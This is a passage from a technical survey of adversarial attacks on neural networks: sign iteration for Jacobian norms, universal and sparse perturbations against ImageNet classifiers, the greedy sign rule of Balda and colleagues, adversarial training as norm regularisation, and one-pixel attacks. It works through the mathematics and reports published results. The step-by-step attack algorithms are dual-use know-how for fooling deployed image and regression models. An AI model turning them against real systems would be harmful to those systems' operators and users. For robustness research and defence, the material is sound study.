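The iteration stops when xₖ(Gx)ₖ is at least zero for every k, which is a weak condition. Flipping the sign xₖ alone changes ‖Jx‖² by 4(Gₖₖ − xₖ(Gx)ₖ), so a flip still helps whenever xₖ(Gx)ₖ is smaller than Gₖₖ, the squared length of column k. The iteration can miss such a flip because its linear bound leaves out ‖J(z − x)‖², the extra gain from flipping a whole sign. This happens for the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (3, −1) when the iteration starts from (+, +).

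No theorem rules this out for general matrices. In *Computing the norm of nonnegative matrices*, Gautier, Hein and Tudisco (2020) call the power method the best known technique for p→q norms and prove that it reaches the true maximum for certain classes of matrices without negative entries. This result does not help with sign patterns, because when J has no negative entries, the best pattern simply gives every input the same sign and can be found without iteration.

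The method can also fail on norms that are easy to compute. In *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025) apply it to the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, whose 2→∞ norm, the length of its longest row, is 2. If the second entry of the random starting vector is more than twice the first in absolute value, the method selects the second row and returns 1. With a Gaussian start, this happens with probability (2/π) arctan(1/2) ≈ 0.295. Keeping the largest result from ten independent starts would reduce the risk to about five in a million for this matrix, but nobody knows the corresponding figure for a network's Jacobian.

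### One perturbation for every image

Khrulkov and Oseledets used the method to build universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single η that changes the predicted class of most images when added to them. Its fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted class it changes.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had introduced such perturbations shortly before. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes their algorithm, which goes through a set of images one at a time. When the current η does not fool the network on an image, the algorithm computes the smallest additional change that does, adds it to η and projects the result back within the size limit.

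Khrulkov and Oseledets replaced this loop with one matrix norm. They chose a hidden layer and maximised the sum of ‖J(xⱼ)η‖_q^q over a batch of images xⱼ, where J(xⱼ) is the Jacobian of that layer at xⱼ. The sum equals ‖Jη‖_q^q for the stacked matrix J, so Boyd's method applies directly. The attack needs no labels, but it assumes that a large disturbance in an early layer will grow through the network and change the answer.

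They set p = ∞ and used q = 10 as a smooth substitute for q = ∞, so this experiment concerns the ∞→10 norm. Step 3 raises each output change to the ninth power, so the few outputs that change most determine nearly all the signs. ‖Jx‖_q still cannot fall from one step to the next, because it is convex in x for every q ≥ 1.

All the perturbations used the same 64 images and a budget of 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. They were tested on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The value converged in about 60 iterations. The table gives the results for VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet50, another image classifier. "Singular value" here means the value of ‖Jη‖₁₀ that the method reached for an η of ℓ∞ size 1.

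| Network | Layer | Singular value | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | block2_pool | 1,165.74 | 0.52 |
| VGG-16 | block3_conv1 | 2,200.08 | 0.39 |
| VGG-16 | block3_conv2 | 3,146.66 | 0.50 |
| VGG-16 | block3_conv3 | 6,282.64 | 0.50 |
| VGG-19 | block2_pool | 784.82 | 0.60 |
| VGG-19 | block3_conv1 | 1,274.99 | 0.33 |
| VGG-19 | block3_conv2 | 1,600.77 | 0.50 |
| VGG-19 | block3_conv3 | 3,063.72 | 0.52 |
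| ResNet50 | conv1 | 59.69 | 0.44 |
| ResNet50 | res3c_branch2a | 19.21 | 0.35 |
| ResNet50 | bn5a_branch2c | 138.81 | 0.34 |
| ResNet50 | activation_8 | 15.55 | 0.34 |

A larger singular value did not mean a higher fooling rate. In both VGG networks, the layer with the smallest value gave the best attack, and in ResNet50 the layer with the largest value tied for the worst. Khrulkov and Oseledets see a rough correspondence between the two when comparing whole networks, with VGG-19 having the largest singular values overall and ResNet50 the smallest. But for the four VGG layers in the table, the values for VGG-16 are 1.5 to 2 times those for VGG-19, even though VGG-19's best fooling rate is higher.

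At the best layer of VGG-19, the attack reached a fooling rate of 56% with only 16 images. With q = 5, the best setting found, the rate levelled off at about 63%. The computation took about a minute with 32 images and 30 iterations. The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took about ten minutes on 128 images and reached a fooling rate of roughly 20%. It needed about 3,000 images to reach 60%.

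The singular-vector attack did much worse in a more recent comparison. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, ran many attacks on eight versions of ResNet50. The singular-vector attack lowered the accuracy of the ordinary supervised version from 76.1% to 64.28%. The older method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lowered it to 13.67%, and FG-UAP, a 2023 attack on the features in a network's last layers, lowered it to 1.89%. The amount of data may explain part of the reversal, since the older method improves with more images. Even so, a loss of 12 percentage points is small compared with the 44% fooling rate of 2017, which suggests that the choice of layer, q and budget matters a great deal.

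### Changing only a few pixels

Sign iteration changes every pixel by the full budget. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) adapts it to perturbations with at most k nonzero entries. The only change is that, after step 3, the algorithm keeps the k entries of d that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. Step 4 then takes signs as before. This choice is optimal for the linear problem, because an entry dᵢ contributes |dᵢ| to the objective if its pixel may change and nothing otherwise. For a fixed k, the monotonicity proof still holds with z restricted to patterns with at most k nonzero entries.

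Truncated iterations of this kind easily settle on a poor set of pixels, so the algorithm starts with a large k and lowers it in stages. The value can fall each time k is lowered.

Kuvshinova and colleagues built each perturbation from 256 ImageNet images and let it alter 5% of the pixels, either singly or in square patches. They used another 5,000 images to choose the layer, the patch size and q, and tested on the rest of the validation set. The search over these settings took 765 GPU-hours for nine networks. They ran a similar search over layers and q for the dense singular-vector attack.

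| Network | Sparse attack, fooling rate (%) | Dense attack, fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 94.84 | 35.93 |
| ResNet101 | 94.57 | 50.05 |
| WideResNet101 | 94.36 | 36.35 |
| DenseNet161 | 89.11 | 34.25 |
| InceptionV3 | 85.04 | 27.88 |
| ViT base | 52.50 | 26.01 |
| DEIT base | 43.37 | 31.10 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 37.09 | 34.44 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 15.22 | 13.49 |

The attacks in the two columns had very different limits. The dense attack could change each entry by 10/255 of the pixel range, while the sparse one could use the whole range. Changing 5% of the entries by the full range gives a perturbation with 1.3 times the ℓ1 size of the dense one and 5.7 times its Euclidean length. A second experiment gives a fairer comparison. Kuvshinova and colleagues lowered k until the sparse attack did only as well as the dense one, which took between 0.27% and 0.56% of the pixels on four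 of the networks. By the same arithmetic, those perturbations have 1.3 to 1.9 times the Euclidean length of the dense ones but at most a seventh of their ℓ1 size. A few large changes were thus efficient in terms of ℓ1 size, though they are visible in the image.

The sparse attack worked best with q = 1 on all nine networks, whereas Khrulkov and Oseledets had found q = 5 best for the dense attack on VGG-19. Kuvshinova and colleagues also saw the dense attack weaken on most of their networks as q grew. The output norm q therefore needs tuning for each case.

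Perturbations computed for one network also fooled others. The InceptionV3 perturbation fooled ResNet101 on 98.01% of images and ViT on 58.31%, more than the perturbations computed for those two networks. The same was true for DenseNet161, ResNet152 and WideResNet101. For each of these five networks, a better perturbation of about the same sparsity existed, but the method did not find it. Either the iteration stopped at a local optimum or disturbing a hidden layer is an imperfect proxy for changing the predicted class.

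A median filter is an obvious defence because it removes isolated extreme values by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. It lowered the fooling rate on EfficientNetB3 from 15.22% to 9.13%, but on DenseNet161 the rate stayed at 79.66% or higher for every filter size tested.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the norm

Adversarial training defends a network by running an attack such as PGD at every training step and training on the altered inputs. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that under certain conditions this amounts to adding the Jacobian norm to the training loss.

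Their argument concerns networks with ReLU activations. The input space of such a network divides into cells, and inside each cell the network is exactly linear. Suppose the attack's whole ε-box lies in one cell, and the attacker maximises the distance ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖₂ between the outputs. This distance equals ‖Jη‖₂, and its gradient is a positive multiple of JᵀJη. If PGD's step size is at least 2ε, its projection back into the box wipes out the old η completely and leaves

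η ← ε · sign(JᵀJη).

PGD with large steps is therefore sign iteration. A single step from a random start is FGSM from a random point near x, as Balda and colleagues noted in 2018. The general theorem holds in the limit of infinitely large steps, for every combination of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ as input and output norms. In each case, adversarial training minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple of ε‖J‖_{p→q}, with J evaluated at each training input.

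The theorem equates two algorithms, so it doesn't guarantee that training penalises the true ∞→2 norm. The power method can stop below that norm, and training penalises the value it reaches, which is only a lower bound. In practice, adversarial training also tends to use small steps and a classification loss, and the box usually crosses many cells. Roth and colleagues argue that the correspondence still holds approximately as long as the Jacobian stays nearly constant over the box.

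They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a 7-layer convolutional network and a larger one, WRN-28-10. They trained one version of each network adversarially and another with a penalty on the largest singular value of its Jacobian at the training inputs, setting the penalty's strength to give the same accuracy on unaltered images. The two versions were equally robust to attack, and in the 7-layer network, where the singular values were measured, both methods had shrunk them. An older penalty, on the largest singular value of each weight matrix separately, had almost no effect on the Jacobian's singular values or the robustness. These measurements concern the 2→2 norm, for which the power method is reliable, so they are weaker evidence about sign patterns.

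Roth and colleagues also use the correspondence to explain why training against single-step attacks protects poorly against iterative ones. One gradient step corresponds to one power iteration, and its result is usually far from the singular vector that repeated iterations converge to.

A penalty of this kind needs several power iterations per training step, which must run one after another. Tsyganov and colleagues propose a method for estimating the largest row or column length of a matrix, using products that can all run in parallel. For a random sign vector x, multiplying each entry of AAᵀx by the matching entry of x gives, on average, the squared lengths of the rows of A. Their algorithm averages the results over several random vectors, picks the row with the largest estimate and computes that row's length exactly. Applied to the transpose of the Jacobian, it estimates the Jacobian's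 1→2 norm. Using this estimate as a penalty in image classification led to better accuracy on new images than the penalty of Roth and colleagues.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Matrix-free power iteration has since become routine in studies of networks, mostly for computing the ordinary largest singular value. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) applies it to models that repeatedly update an internal state, with ten iterations per Jacobian. Across 1,100 test points, 98.6% of the results met the convergence criterion.

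Some recent work replaces the forward product with a finite difference, (f(x + hv) − f(x))/h for a small h, which needs only ordinary evaluations of the network. *JIVE* (2026) does this to find directions in which an image generator's output varies most, and uses them to make the samples more diverse. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) differentiates with respect to the network's weights instead of its inputs. It uses a difference centred on the current weights, so each iteration takes about three forward passes and one backward pass.

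The idea of stacking many inputs into one matrix reappears in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026), which attacks neural networks that decode radio signals. One of its attacks, UAP-PCA, computes a universal perturbation in closed form from the second-moment matrix of the loss gradients at many received signals. If those gradients are the rows of a matrix A, the second-moment matrix is AᵀA up to a constant factor, the same kind of matrix that the power method multiplies by.

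The top singular vector is the right direction only when the attacker wants to move the output as far as possible from its current value. If the output already has an error e and the attacker wants to increase it, the goal is to maximize the squared error ‖e + Jη‖². For small η, the term 2eᵀJη dominates the change, so the best direction under a Euclidean budget is Jᵀe, which takes one reverse product and no iteration. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) works this out for networks that approximate the solutions of differential equations. The two directions are close only if the existing error lies mainly along the output direction that the Jacobian amplifies most.

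## 2018: choosing signs greedily instead of solving the semidefinite program

An attacker can use the direction Jᵀe only if they know the network's existing error e, and someone attacking a colourisation network usually doesn't. In two papers from March and December 2018, Balda, Behboodi and Mathar treated the error as zero, which reduces the attack to computing the ∞→2 norm of the Jacobian. They replaced the semidefinite program with a greedy rule that fixes one sign at a time. The rule is fast and never does worse than random signs do on average, but for some matrices it achieves only a small part of the possible damage. For networks whose Jacobian is too large to store, they linearised the loss instead, which is sign iteration in another form.

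### The quadratic problem

Let y be the correct output and e = f(x) − y the network's error on the unaltered input. Replacing the network with its linear approximation gives

‖f(x + η) − y‖² ≈ ‖e‖² + 2eᵀJη + ‖Jη‖².

In the March paper, Balda and colleagues measured damage by the change in the network's own output, so e never appeared. In the December paper, Balda and colleagues started from the squared error and then assumed y ≈ f(x), meaning that the network is nearly right before the attack. Both routes lead to the same problem:

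maximise ‖Jη‖² subject to |ηₖ| ≤ ε for every k.

Under this assumption, η and −η have the same value in the problem, although one may push the output away from y and the other towards it. For an autoencoder, the attacker could use the term that the assumption drops, because the correct output is the input image itself.

Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, make the same assumption but correct for it afterwards. They compute η from the Jacobian alone, run the network on both x + η and x − η, and keep whichever input gives the output further from the true answer. Their attack covers the six easy combinations of input and output norms and leaves out ∞→2. This made no difference in their experiments because every network predicted a single number, such as a flight's arrival time. The Jacobian then has one row, so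 FGSM's sign rule gives the best ℓ∞ perturbation. On a network that estimates the age of abalones, their ℓ2 attack changed the prediction by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for random noise of the same size.

### The greedy sign rule

The greedy rule in the December paper sets each sign without accounting for the inputs it has not yet reached. Here jₖ denotes column k of the Jacobian.

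1. Compute the Euclidean length of every column and sort the columns from longest to shortest.
2. Give the first column a plus sign and let the running sum s equal that column.
3. Take the next column jₖ and compute its dot product with s. Give the column the sign of the dot product, and add the signed column to s.
4. Repeat step 3 until no columns remain, then multiply all the signs by ε.

If a dot product is zero, either sign works. At the end, s is the output change that the signs produce, so its length is the value of the attack for a budget of 1.

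Balda and colleagues introduce the rule as a way to set the three colour values of a single pixel. They then point out that it also gives an ordinary ℓ∞ attack if the group of inputs to be changed is the whole image.

For n inputs and m outputs, the lengths, dot products and additions take about 5nm operations. For an autoencoder on 784-pixel images, that is about 3 million, some 20,000 times fewer than the 6 × 10¹⁰ estimated earlier for an interior-point method that exploits the semidefinite program's structure. Both methods also need the Jacobian, which takes 784 forward products to compute for this network.

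### What the rule guarantees

Balda and colleagues write that "there is no optimality guarantee" for the greedy signs. A weaker guarantee does hold, and its proof takes one line. If ρ is the sign of s · j, then

‖s + ρj‖² = ‖s‖² + 2|s · j| + ‖j‖² ≥ ‖s‖² + ‖j‖².

Every column therefore adds at least its own squared length, and the final value satisfies

‖s‖² ≥ ‖j₁‖² + … + ‖jₙ‖².

The right-hand side is also the average squared value of a random sign pattern. If the attacker has fixed some signs and will choose the rest by coin flips, the expected final squared value is ‖s‖² plus the sum of the squared lengths of the remaining columns. Each greedy step picks the sign that makes this expectation larger, so the final squared value is at least the random average.

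In MaxCut, the matrix B of a graph has two nonzero entries in each row, so its squared column lengths add up to twice the number of edges. Since ‖Bx‖² is four times the number of edges cut, the bound implies that the greedy split cuts at least half of all edges, and therefore at least half as many as the largest possible cut. Semidefinite programming with random rounding raises the bound to 87.8% of the largest possible cut.

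Jacobians can be much worse because their columns may have positive dot products with one another. If all n columns point in nearly the same direction, the output change can be as long as the sum of their lengths. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

‖J‖²_{∞→2} ≤ (‖j₁‖ + … + ‖jₙ‖)² ≤ n(‖j₁‖² + … + ‖jₙ‖²).

The greedy value is therefore at least 1/√n of the optimum in length, or 1/n when both are squared. For 784 inputs, that guarantees at least 1/28 of the largest first-order damage. The semidefinite program guarantees 79.8% for any number of inputs.

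The rule can also use a known error e without extra computation, though the December paper does not do this. If the running sum starts at e/ε instead of zero, the rule accounts for the error when choosing each sign. By the same argument, the final squared error is then at least ‖e‖² plus ε² times the sum of the squared column lengths.

### An example with three columns

Let J have rows (5, 1, 2) and (0, 4, −2). Its columns are (5, 0), (1, 4) and (2, −2), with squared lengths 25, 17 and 8, so they are already in order from longest to shortest. The rule gives (5, 0) a plus sign. The dot product of (5, 0) with (1, 4) is 5, so the second sign is also plus and the running sum becomes (6, 4). The dot product of (6, 4) with (2, −2) is 4, so the third sign is plus. The final sum is (8, 2), with squared length 68.

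The exact answer is 72. The dot products between the columns are 5 for the first and second, 10 for the first and third, and −6 for the second and third. For a sign pattern x, therefore,

‖Jx‖² = 50 + 10x₁x₂ + 20x₁x₃ − 12x₂x₃.

No sign pattern makes all three cross terms positive. The best choice, x = (+, −, +), makes only the smallest one negative and gives an output change of (6, −6). The greedy rule sets the second sign before using the third column, so it gains 10 and then must lose 12.

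The table compares the methods on this matrix. All values are squared lengths, and reversing every sign leaves them unchanged.

| Method | Value | What it gives the attacker or defender |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs, on average | 50 | an attack |
| Greedy rule, longest column first | 68 | an attack, signs (+, +, +) |
| Sign iteration from the top singular vector | 68 | an attack, signs (+, +, +) |
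| Exact maximum | 72 | the best attack, signs (+, −, +) |
| Semidefinite program | 220/3 ≈ 73.3 | an upper bound |
| n times the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ | 90 | an upper bound |

Sorting the columns from longest to shortest gives a worse result here. Four of the six possible orders, including shortest first, reach 72. The other two, which start with the first two columns in either order, reach only 68. The guarantee doesn't depend on the order, and Balda and colleagues give no reason for putting the longest columns first.

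Sign iteration does no better from its most natural starting point, the signs of the top singular vector of J. That vector is proportional to (5, 1, 2), so the signs are all plus. The resulting output change, (8, 2), has dot products 40, 16 and 12 with the columns. These are all positive, so the iteration stops at once. But flipping only the second sign would raise the value to 72, because the second column's dot product, 16, is less than its squared length, 17. Testing single flips after either method takes little computation once the columns are in memory, and in this example it finds the optimum.

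The semidefinite bound comes with a short proof. Taking y = (100/3, 20, 20) in the dual problem gives the identity

‖Jx‖² = 220/3 − (5x₁ − 3x₂ − 6x₃)²/3

for every sign pattern x. The squared term is never negative, so no pattern exceeds 220/3. Signs cannot make 5x₁ − 3x₂ − 6x₃ exactly zero. The closest they come is ±2, which gives 72. Unit vectors can reach zero, because 5, 3 and 6 are the sides of a triangle, and the relaxation gains its extra 4/3 in this way.

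In that triangle, the first input's arrow is 93.8° from the second's and, on the other side, 29.9° from the third's. A random line through the origin gives the optimal signs when it separates the second arrow from the other two, which happens with probability 93.8/180 ≈ 0.52. It leaves all three on one side with probability 0.31, for a value of 68, and separates the third from the other two with probability 0.17, for a value of 52. A single rounding therefore averages about 67.4, slightly less than the greedy rule, but the probability that ten roundings all miss the optimum is less than one in a thousand.

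### A matrix on which the greedy rule fails

In the example, the greedy rule loses only about 3% of the length. It can lose far more if small conflicts among early columns hide a direction they all share.

Take an even number M of columns, arranged in M/2 pairs. The two columns of pair j are (1, Leⱼ) and (1, −Leⱼ), where L is slightly larger than 1 and eⱼ has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Every column affects the first output, and each pair also affects one output that no other pair affects.

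Suppose the attacker processes the columns pair by pair. Within a pair, the dot product is 1 − L², which is just below zero, so the rule gives the columns opposite signs. Their contributions to the shared output cancel, leaving a vector of length 2L on the pair's own output. The next pair starts with nothing accumulated on the shared output and goes the same way. At the end, the squared length is

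(M/2)(2L)² = 2L²M.

Making every sign positive would cancel the private outputs and add up the shared one, giving a squared length of M². This is the optimum whenever M exceeds 2L². For M = 100 and L² = 1.1, the greedy attack reaches a squared length of 220, while the optimum is 10,000, so its output change is less than 15% of the maximum length. Random signs do almost as well, with an average squared length of 210.

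All the columns have the same length, so sorting by length does not determine their order. The greedy method would reach the optimum if it processed the first column of every pair before any second column. It can be forced into the bad order, one pair at a time, by lengthening the columns of the first pair slightly, those of the second pair a little less, and so on. This has almost no effect on the values.

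Flipping any one of the greedy signs lowers the squared value by 0.4, and sign iteration leaves them unchanged. Sign iteration finds the optimum immediately if it starts from the top singular vector, because all entries of that vector are equal. It also succeeds from about 92% of random sign patterns, because when one sign is clearly more common, all the columns take it within two steps. The semidefinite program solves this case exactly, with an upper bound of 10,000, and every rounding gives the best signs.

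Nothing suggests that a trained network's Jacobian looks like this matrix. But the mechanism is plausible for images, where many pixels may share a weak effect, such as on overall brightness, and have stronger effects on separate parts of the output. An attacker can guard against it with little extra computation by running both the greedy rule and sign iteration and keeping the better result.

### Linearising the loss when the Jacobian is too large

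The greedy rule needs every column of the Jacobian. Balda and colleagues consider this impractical for the autoencoder described earlier, which has 979,200 inputs and a Jacobian that would fill 3.8 terabytes in single precision.

Time is an obstacle as well as memory. An attacker could save memory by computing the columns one at a time with forward products and storing only their lengths, their signs and the running sum. But this would take one pass over the columns to sort them by length and another to choose the signs, which is nearly two million forward products per image. At a hundredth of a second each, they would take more than five hours.

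The December paper therefore offers another method, which applies the first-order approximation to the loss instead of the network. The gradient of the squared error at a perturbation η is

2J(x + η)ᵀ(f(x + η) − y),

where J(x + η) is the Jacobian at the altered input. Computing it takes one evaluation of the network and one reverse product. The attacker then uses the signs of the gradient, as in FGSM.

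At η = 0, the assumption y = f(x) makes the gradient vanish, so the method starts from a small random perturbation r instead. To first order, f(x + r) − f(x) is Jr, and the gradient is 2JᵀJr. The perturbation after one step is therefore

η = ε · sign(JᵀJr).

This is exactly one step of sign iteration starting from r, with an ordinary evaluation of the network at x + r replacing the forward product. In the three-column example, one step from a random sign pattern gives 52 or 68 with probability 1/4 each and 72 with probability 1/2, for an average of 66. The greedy rule gives 68, which is only slightly better than that average, although the rule has to go through every column.

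Balda and colleagues also repeat the linear step. In each of T rounds, they compute the gradient at the current perturbation, optionally displaced at random, and move every entry of the perturbation by ε/T in the direction of the gradient's sign. The total change in any entry cannot exceed ε, so the method needs no projection.

In an exactly linear network, the small steps have no advantage in themselves. The final perturbation is the average of T sign patterns, each multiplied by ε, so the output change it causes can't be larger than the largest change from any one of those patterns. Repetition can still help because later rounds may find better signs, as in sign iteration, and because each round in a real network uses the Jacobian at the current point.

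They did not repeat the greedy attack in this way. After the first step, the output no longer matches y, so the assumption that removed the linear term no longer holds. Starting the running sum from the current error, as described above, would fix this but require computing a new Jacobian in every round.

A summary table in the December paper appears to swap the solutions of the quadratic and linear problems, and Balda Cañizares repeats the swap in his doctoral thesis, *Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks in the Presence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019). The formulas in the text of both works agree with the derivations here.

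### Tests on classifiers

Several attacks on classifiers use the same linear step. They differ in which quantity they linearise, whether they repeat the step and whether they add randomness. The basic iterative method in the table applies FGSM in several small steps. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss for classifiers.

| Attack | Quantity linearised | Repeated | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
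| FGSM | cross-entropy | no | no |
| Basic iterative method | cross-entropy | yes | no |
| PGD | cross-entropy | yes | yes |
| DeepFool | margin over the class that looks easiest to reach | yes | no |
| Balda and colleagues | margin over the highest-scoring other class | optional | optional |

DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that closes the linearised margin, whereas Balda and colleagues limit the size of the perturbation and reduce the margin as far as possible within that limit. Their problem always has a solution, but the solution may not change the predicted class.

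They tested these attacks on two networks that classify MNIST digits (a fully connected network with hidden layers of 150 and 100 units, and the convolutional network LeNet-5) and two that classify CIFAR-10 photographs (Network in Network and a 40-layer DenseNet). For a range of ℓ∞ budgets, they measured the share of correctly classified images that each attack caused the network to misclassify.

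Balda and colleagues' single-step attack fooled the networks on more images than FGSM did. A version that needs less computation, which lowers the score of the predicted class and ignores the other classes, did about as well as FGSM. They report that their repeated attack outperformed both DeepFool and PGD. Repeated attacks generally did better than single-step ones, but not always by much on the fully connected network and Network in Network. They add that PGD may still be the better choice for adversarial training.

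The choice of loss is one likely reason for the advantage over FGSM. The gradient of cross-entropy mixes the directions towards all the other classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities, while the gradient of the margin involves only one competing class. These comparisons don't test the greedy rule, because the margin is a single number, so its Jacobian has only one row and the signs of that row's entries give the exact solution to first order.

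The results also show that accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. On MNIST, the more accurate network was harder to fool. LeNet-5 had a test error of 0.9% and the fully connected network 1.7%. DeepFool fooled the fully connected network on more than 99% of images with a budget of 0.076, less than half of what it needed for LeNet-5. On CIFAR-10, the more accurate network was easier to fool. Network in Network had an error of 13.8% and was fooled with a budget of 0.018, while DenseNet had an error of 5.2% and was fooled with little more than half that budget.

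### Tests on autoencoders and colourisation

The March paper contains no regression experiments. For the December paper, Balda and colleagues trained a fully connected autoencoder on MNIST that compresses images by 96%, another on CIFAR-10 that compresses them by 50%, and a colourisation network on STL-10, a set of colour photographs. They used the CIFAR-10 autoencoder only for attacks that change a limited number of pixels.

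They measured output quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), averaged over 20 randomly chosen images. PSNR in decibels is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the squared maximum pixel value divided by the mean squared error, so a drop of 10 dB means a tenfold increase in the mean squared error. They plotted the output PSNR against the PSNR of the altered input, which ranged from about 10 to 40 dB. For pixel values from 0 to 1 and ℓ∞ perturbations that change every pixel by ±ε, this range corresponds to ε from about 0.32 down to 0.01.

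The greedy attack appears only in the MNIST experiment. The autoencoder removed random noise from the sample images but failed to rebuild them after the greedy attack. Averaged over the 20 images, the greedy attack was competitive with linear attacks of 10 and 20 steps, even though it linearises the network only once. This is good evidence that greedy signs can make a useful attack on a small network. It doesn't show how close they come to the best signs, because Balda and colleagues did not compare them with the semidefinite program or an exact optimum. Solving the semidefinite program was feasible at 784 inputs. By the earlier estimate of six seconds per image, all 20 would have taken about two minutes, and each solution applies to every budget.

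The plots also give reason to doubt the assumption y ≈ f(x). The axis for the MNIST autoencoder's output quality ends at about 22 dB, even though the weakest perturbations leave the input at 40 dB. The autoencoder probably already made sizeable errors on unaltered images. If so, the discarded term 2eᵀJη would matter more than ‖Jη‖² at small budgets, and an attack that used it could be stronger.

On the colourisation network, they compared random signs with linear attacks of 1, 10 and 20 steps. Repeated linearisation lowered output quality by more than 10 dB. In one example, the original and altered greyscale pictures look nearly identical, but the network colours them very differently. The comparison with a single step does not separate the effect of better signs from that of an up-to-date Jacobian. Running sign iteration to convergence on the Jacobian at the original image would have separated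 them.

In the 2019 journal version, Balda and colleagues added an attack on real-time object detection. According to the thesis, Balda Cañizares attacked the detection network YOLO on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. He used linear attacks of 5 and 10 steps to raise the network's training loss, which penalises both wrong labels and misplaced boxes. These attacks did severe damage, while the autoencoders had held up better. He and his co-authors concluded that autoencoders are somewhat robust to adversarial perturbations but that other regression networks may not be.

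Later work suggests that weak attacks can make autoencoders look more robust than they are. In *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to layers whose weight matrices have singular values close to zero. The gradient of the output change shrinks as it passes back through these layers, so the attack stalls before finding a damaging perturbation. Their method, GRILL, also starts from small random noise, but maximises the change in the output multiplied by the sum of the changes in the intermediate layers. By the product rule, the gradient of this objective still includes a term from the intermediate layers when the output's own gradient has almost vanished.

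Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested GRILL with ℓ∞ budgets on 2,000 images per setting, using one perturbation for all images. On NVAE, an autoencoder with many layers of this kind, GRILL distorted the output 38% to 57% more than existing attacks did. On DiffAE, which has one such layer, the increase was 14% to 16%. The existing attacks in both comparisons maximised the change in the compressed code instead of the output, because running the decoder at every step took too much computation. On two autoencoders without such layers, a β-VAE and a masked autoencoder, GRILL did about as well as the strongest existing attacks, some of which maximised the output change directly.

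## Single-pixel attacks since 2017

Most of the attacks described so far change every pixel slightly. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed a single pixel and let it take any colour. Their attack uses only the network's class probabilities, so the attacker doesn't need its weights. An attacker who has the weights can use the Jacobian to choose the pixel with far less computation. On small images, even trying every pixel at eight extreme colours takes fewer evaluations of the network than the 2017 attack used on average.

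### The differential-evolution attack

A one-pixel change has five parameters, the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. A 32 × 32 image with 256 levels per channel allows about 17 billion such changes. Su and colleagues searched them with differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidates without using gradients.

1. Draw 400 candidates with random positions and colours.
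2. Make a new candidate for each existing one by combining three randomly chosen members of the population: take one and add half the difference between the other two.
3. Run the network on the image that each new candidate produces. Keep the new candidate if it does better than the one it would replace.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 100 generations, and stop early if the attack is clearly succeeding.

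In a targeted attack, "better" means a higher probability for the wrong class the attacker chose. In an untargeted attack on ImageNet, it meant a lower probability for the true class. A full search takes about 40,000 queries.

Su and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers, using the original test set and another from the competition site Kaggle. The Kaggle set includes rotated, blurred and otherwise degraded images. The table gives the share of images for which the attack changed the predicted class, along with the results of changing random pixels to random colours.

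| Network | Original images (%) | Kaggle images (%) | Random changes, Kaggle images (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 22.60 | 68.71 | 49.70 | 16,000 |
| Network in Network | 35.20 | 72.85 | 41.72 | 12,400 |
| VGG-16 | 31.40 | 63.53 | 15.57 | 20,000 |

The rates on the original images are a better measure of how vulnerable the networks were than the Kaggle rates, which are quoted most often. Unlike the original sample, the Kaggle sample included images that the networks had misclassified before the attack. The networks were also less confident on the Kaggle images, which were degraded. Su and colleagues counted a Kaggle image as fooled if any of nine targeted searches succeeded, but this probably explains little of the gap, because counting the same way on the original images gave 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%.

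On ImageNet, the attack fooled the classifier AlexNet on 16% of 150 images, each 227 × 227 pixels, and took 25,600 queries on average. These images have 50 times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-10, but the attack used the same population size and number of generations.

It is hard to judge how much differential evolution improves on random search, because Su and colleagues describe the random search once as 100 attempts per image and once as 80,000 evaluations. If the figure of 100 is correct, vulnerable pixels must be common in many images.

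*Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) counts the pixels in ten MNIST digits that can each change the network's answer on their own. Symbolic execution treats a pixel's value as an unknown and solves for values that change the answer. An image of a 2 had one attackable pixel out of 784 (about 0.13%), while an image of a 7 had 47 (about 6%).

The pixel's exact position often matters less than these counts suggest. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) found that successful changes often still worked when moved to neighbouring pixels. This points to a weakness in how the network processes a small region rather than in its response to one particular pixel.

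Su and colleagues also suggest that Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, that many small changes add up, may not be needed to account for adversarial examples. However, their single-pixel changes were large, averaging 133 of 255 levels per channel on Network in Network, for an ℓ1 size of about 400 levels. Changing all 3,072 entries of the image by one level has an ℓ1 size of 3,072 levels but less than a quarter of the Euclidean length. One large change and many small ones can both fool a network, so the success of one does not rule out the other.

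### The longest column of the Jacobian

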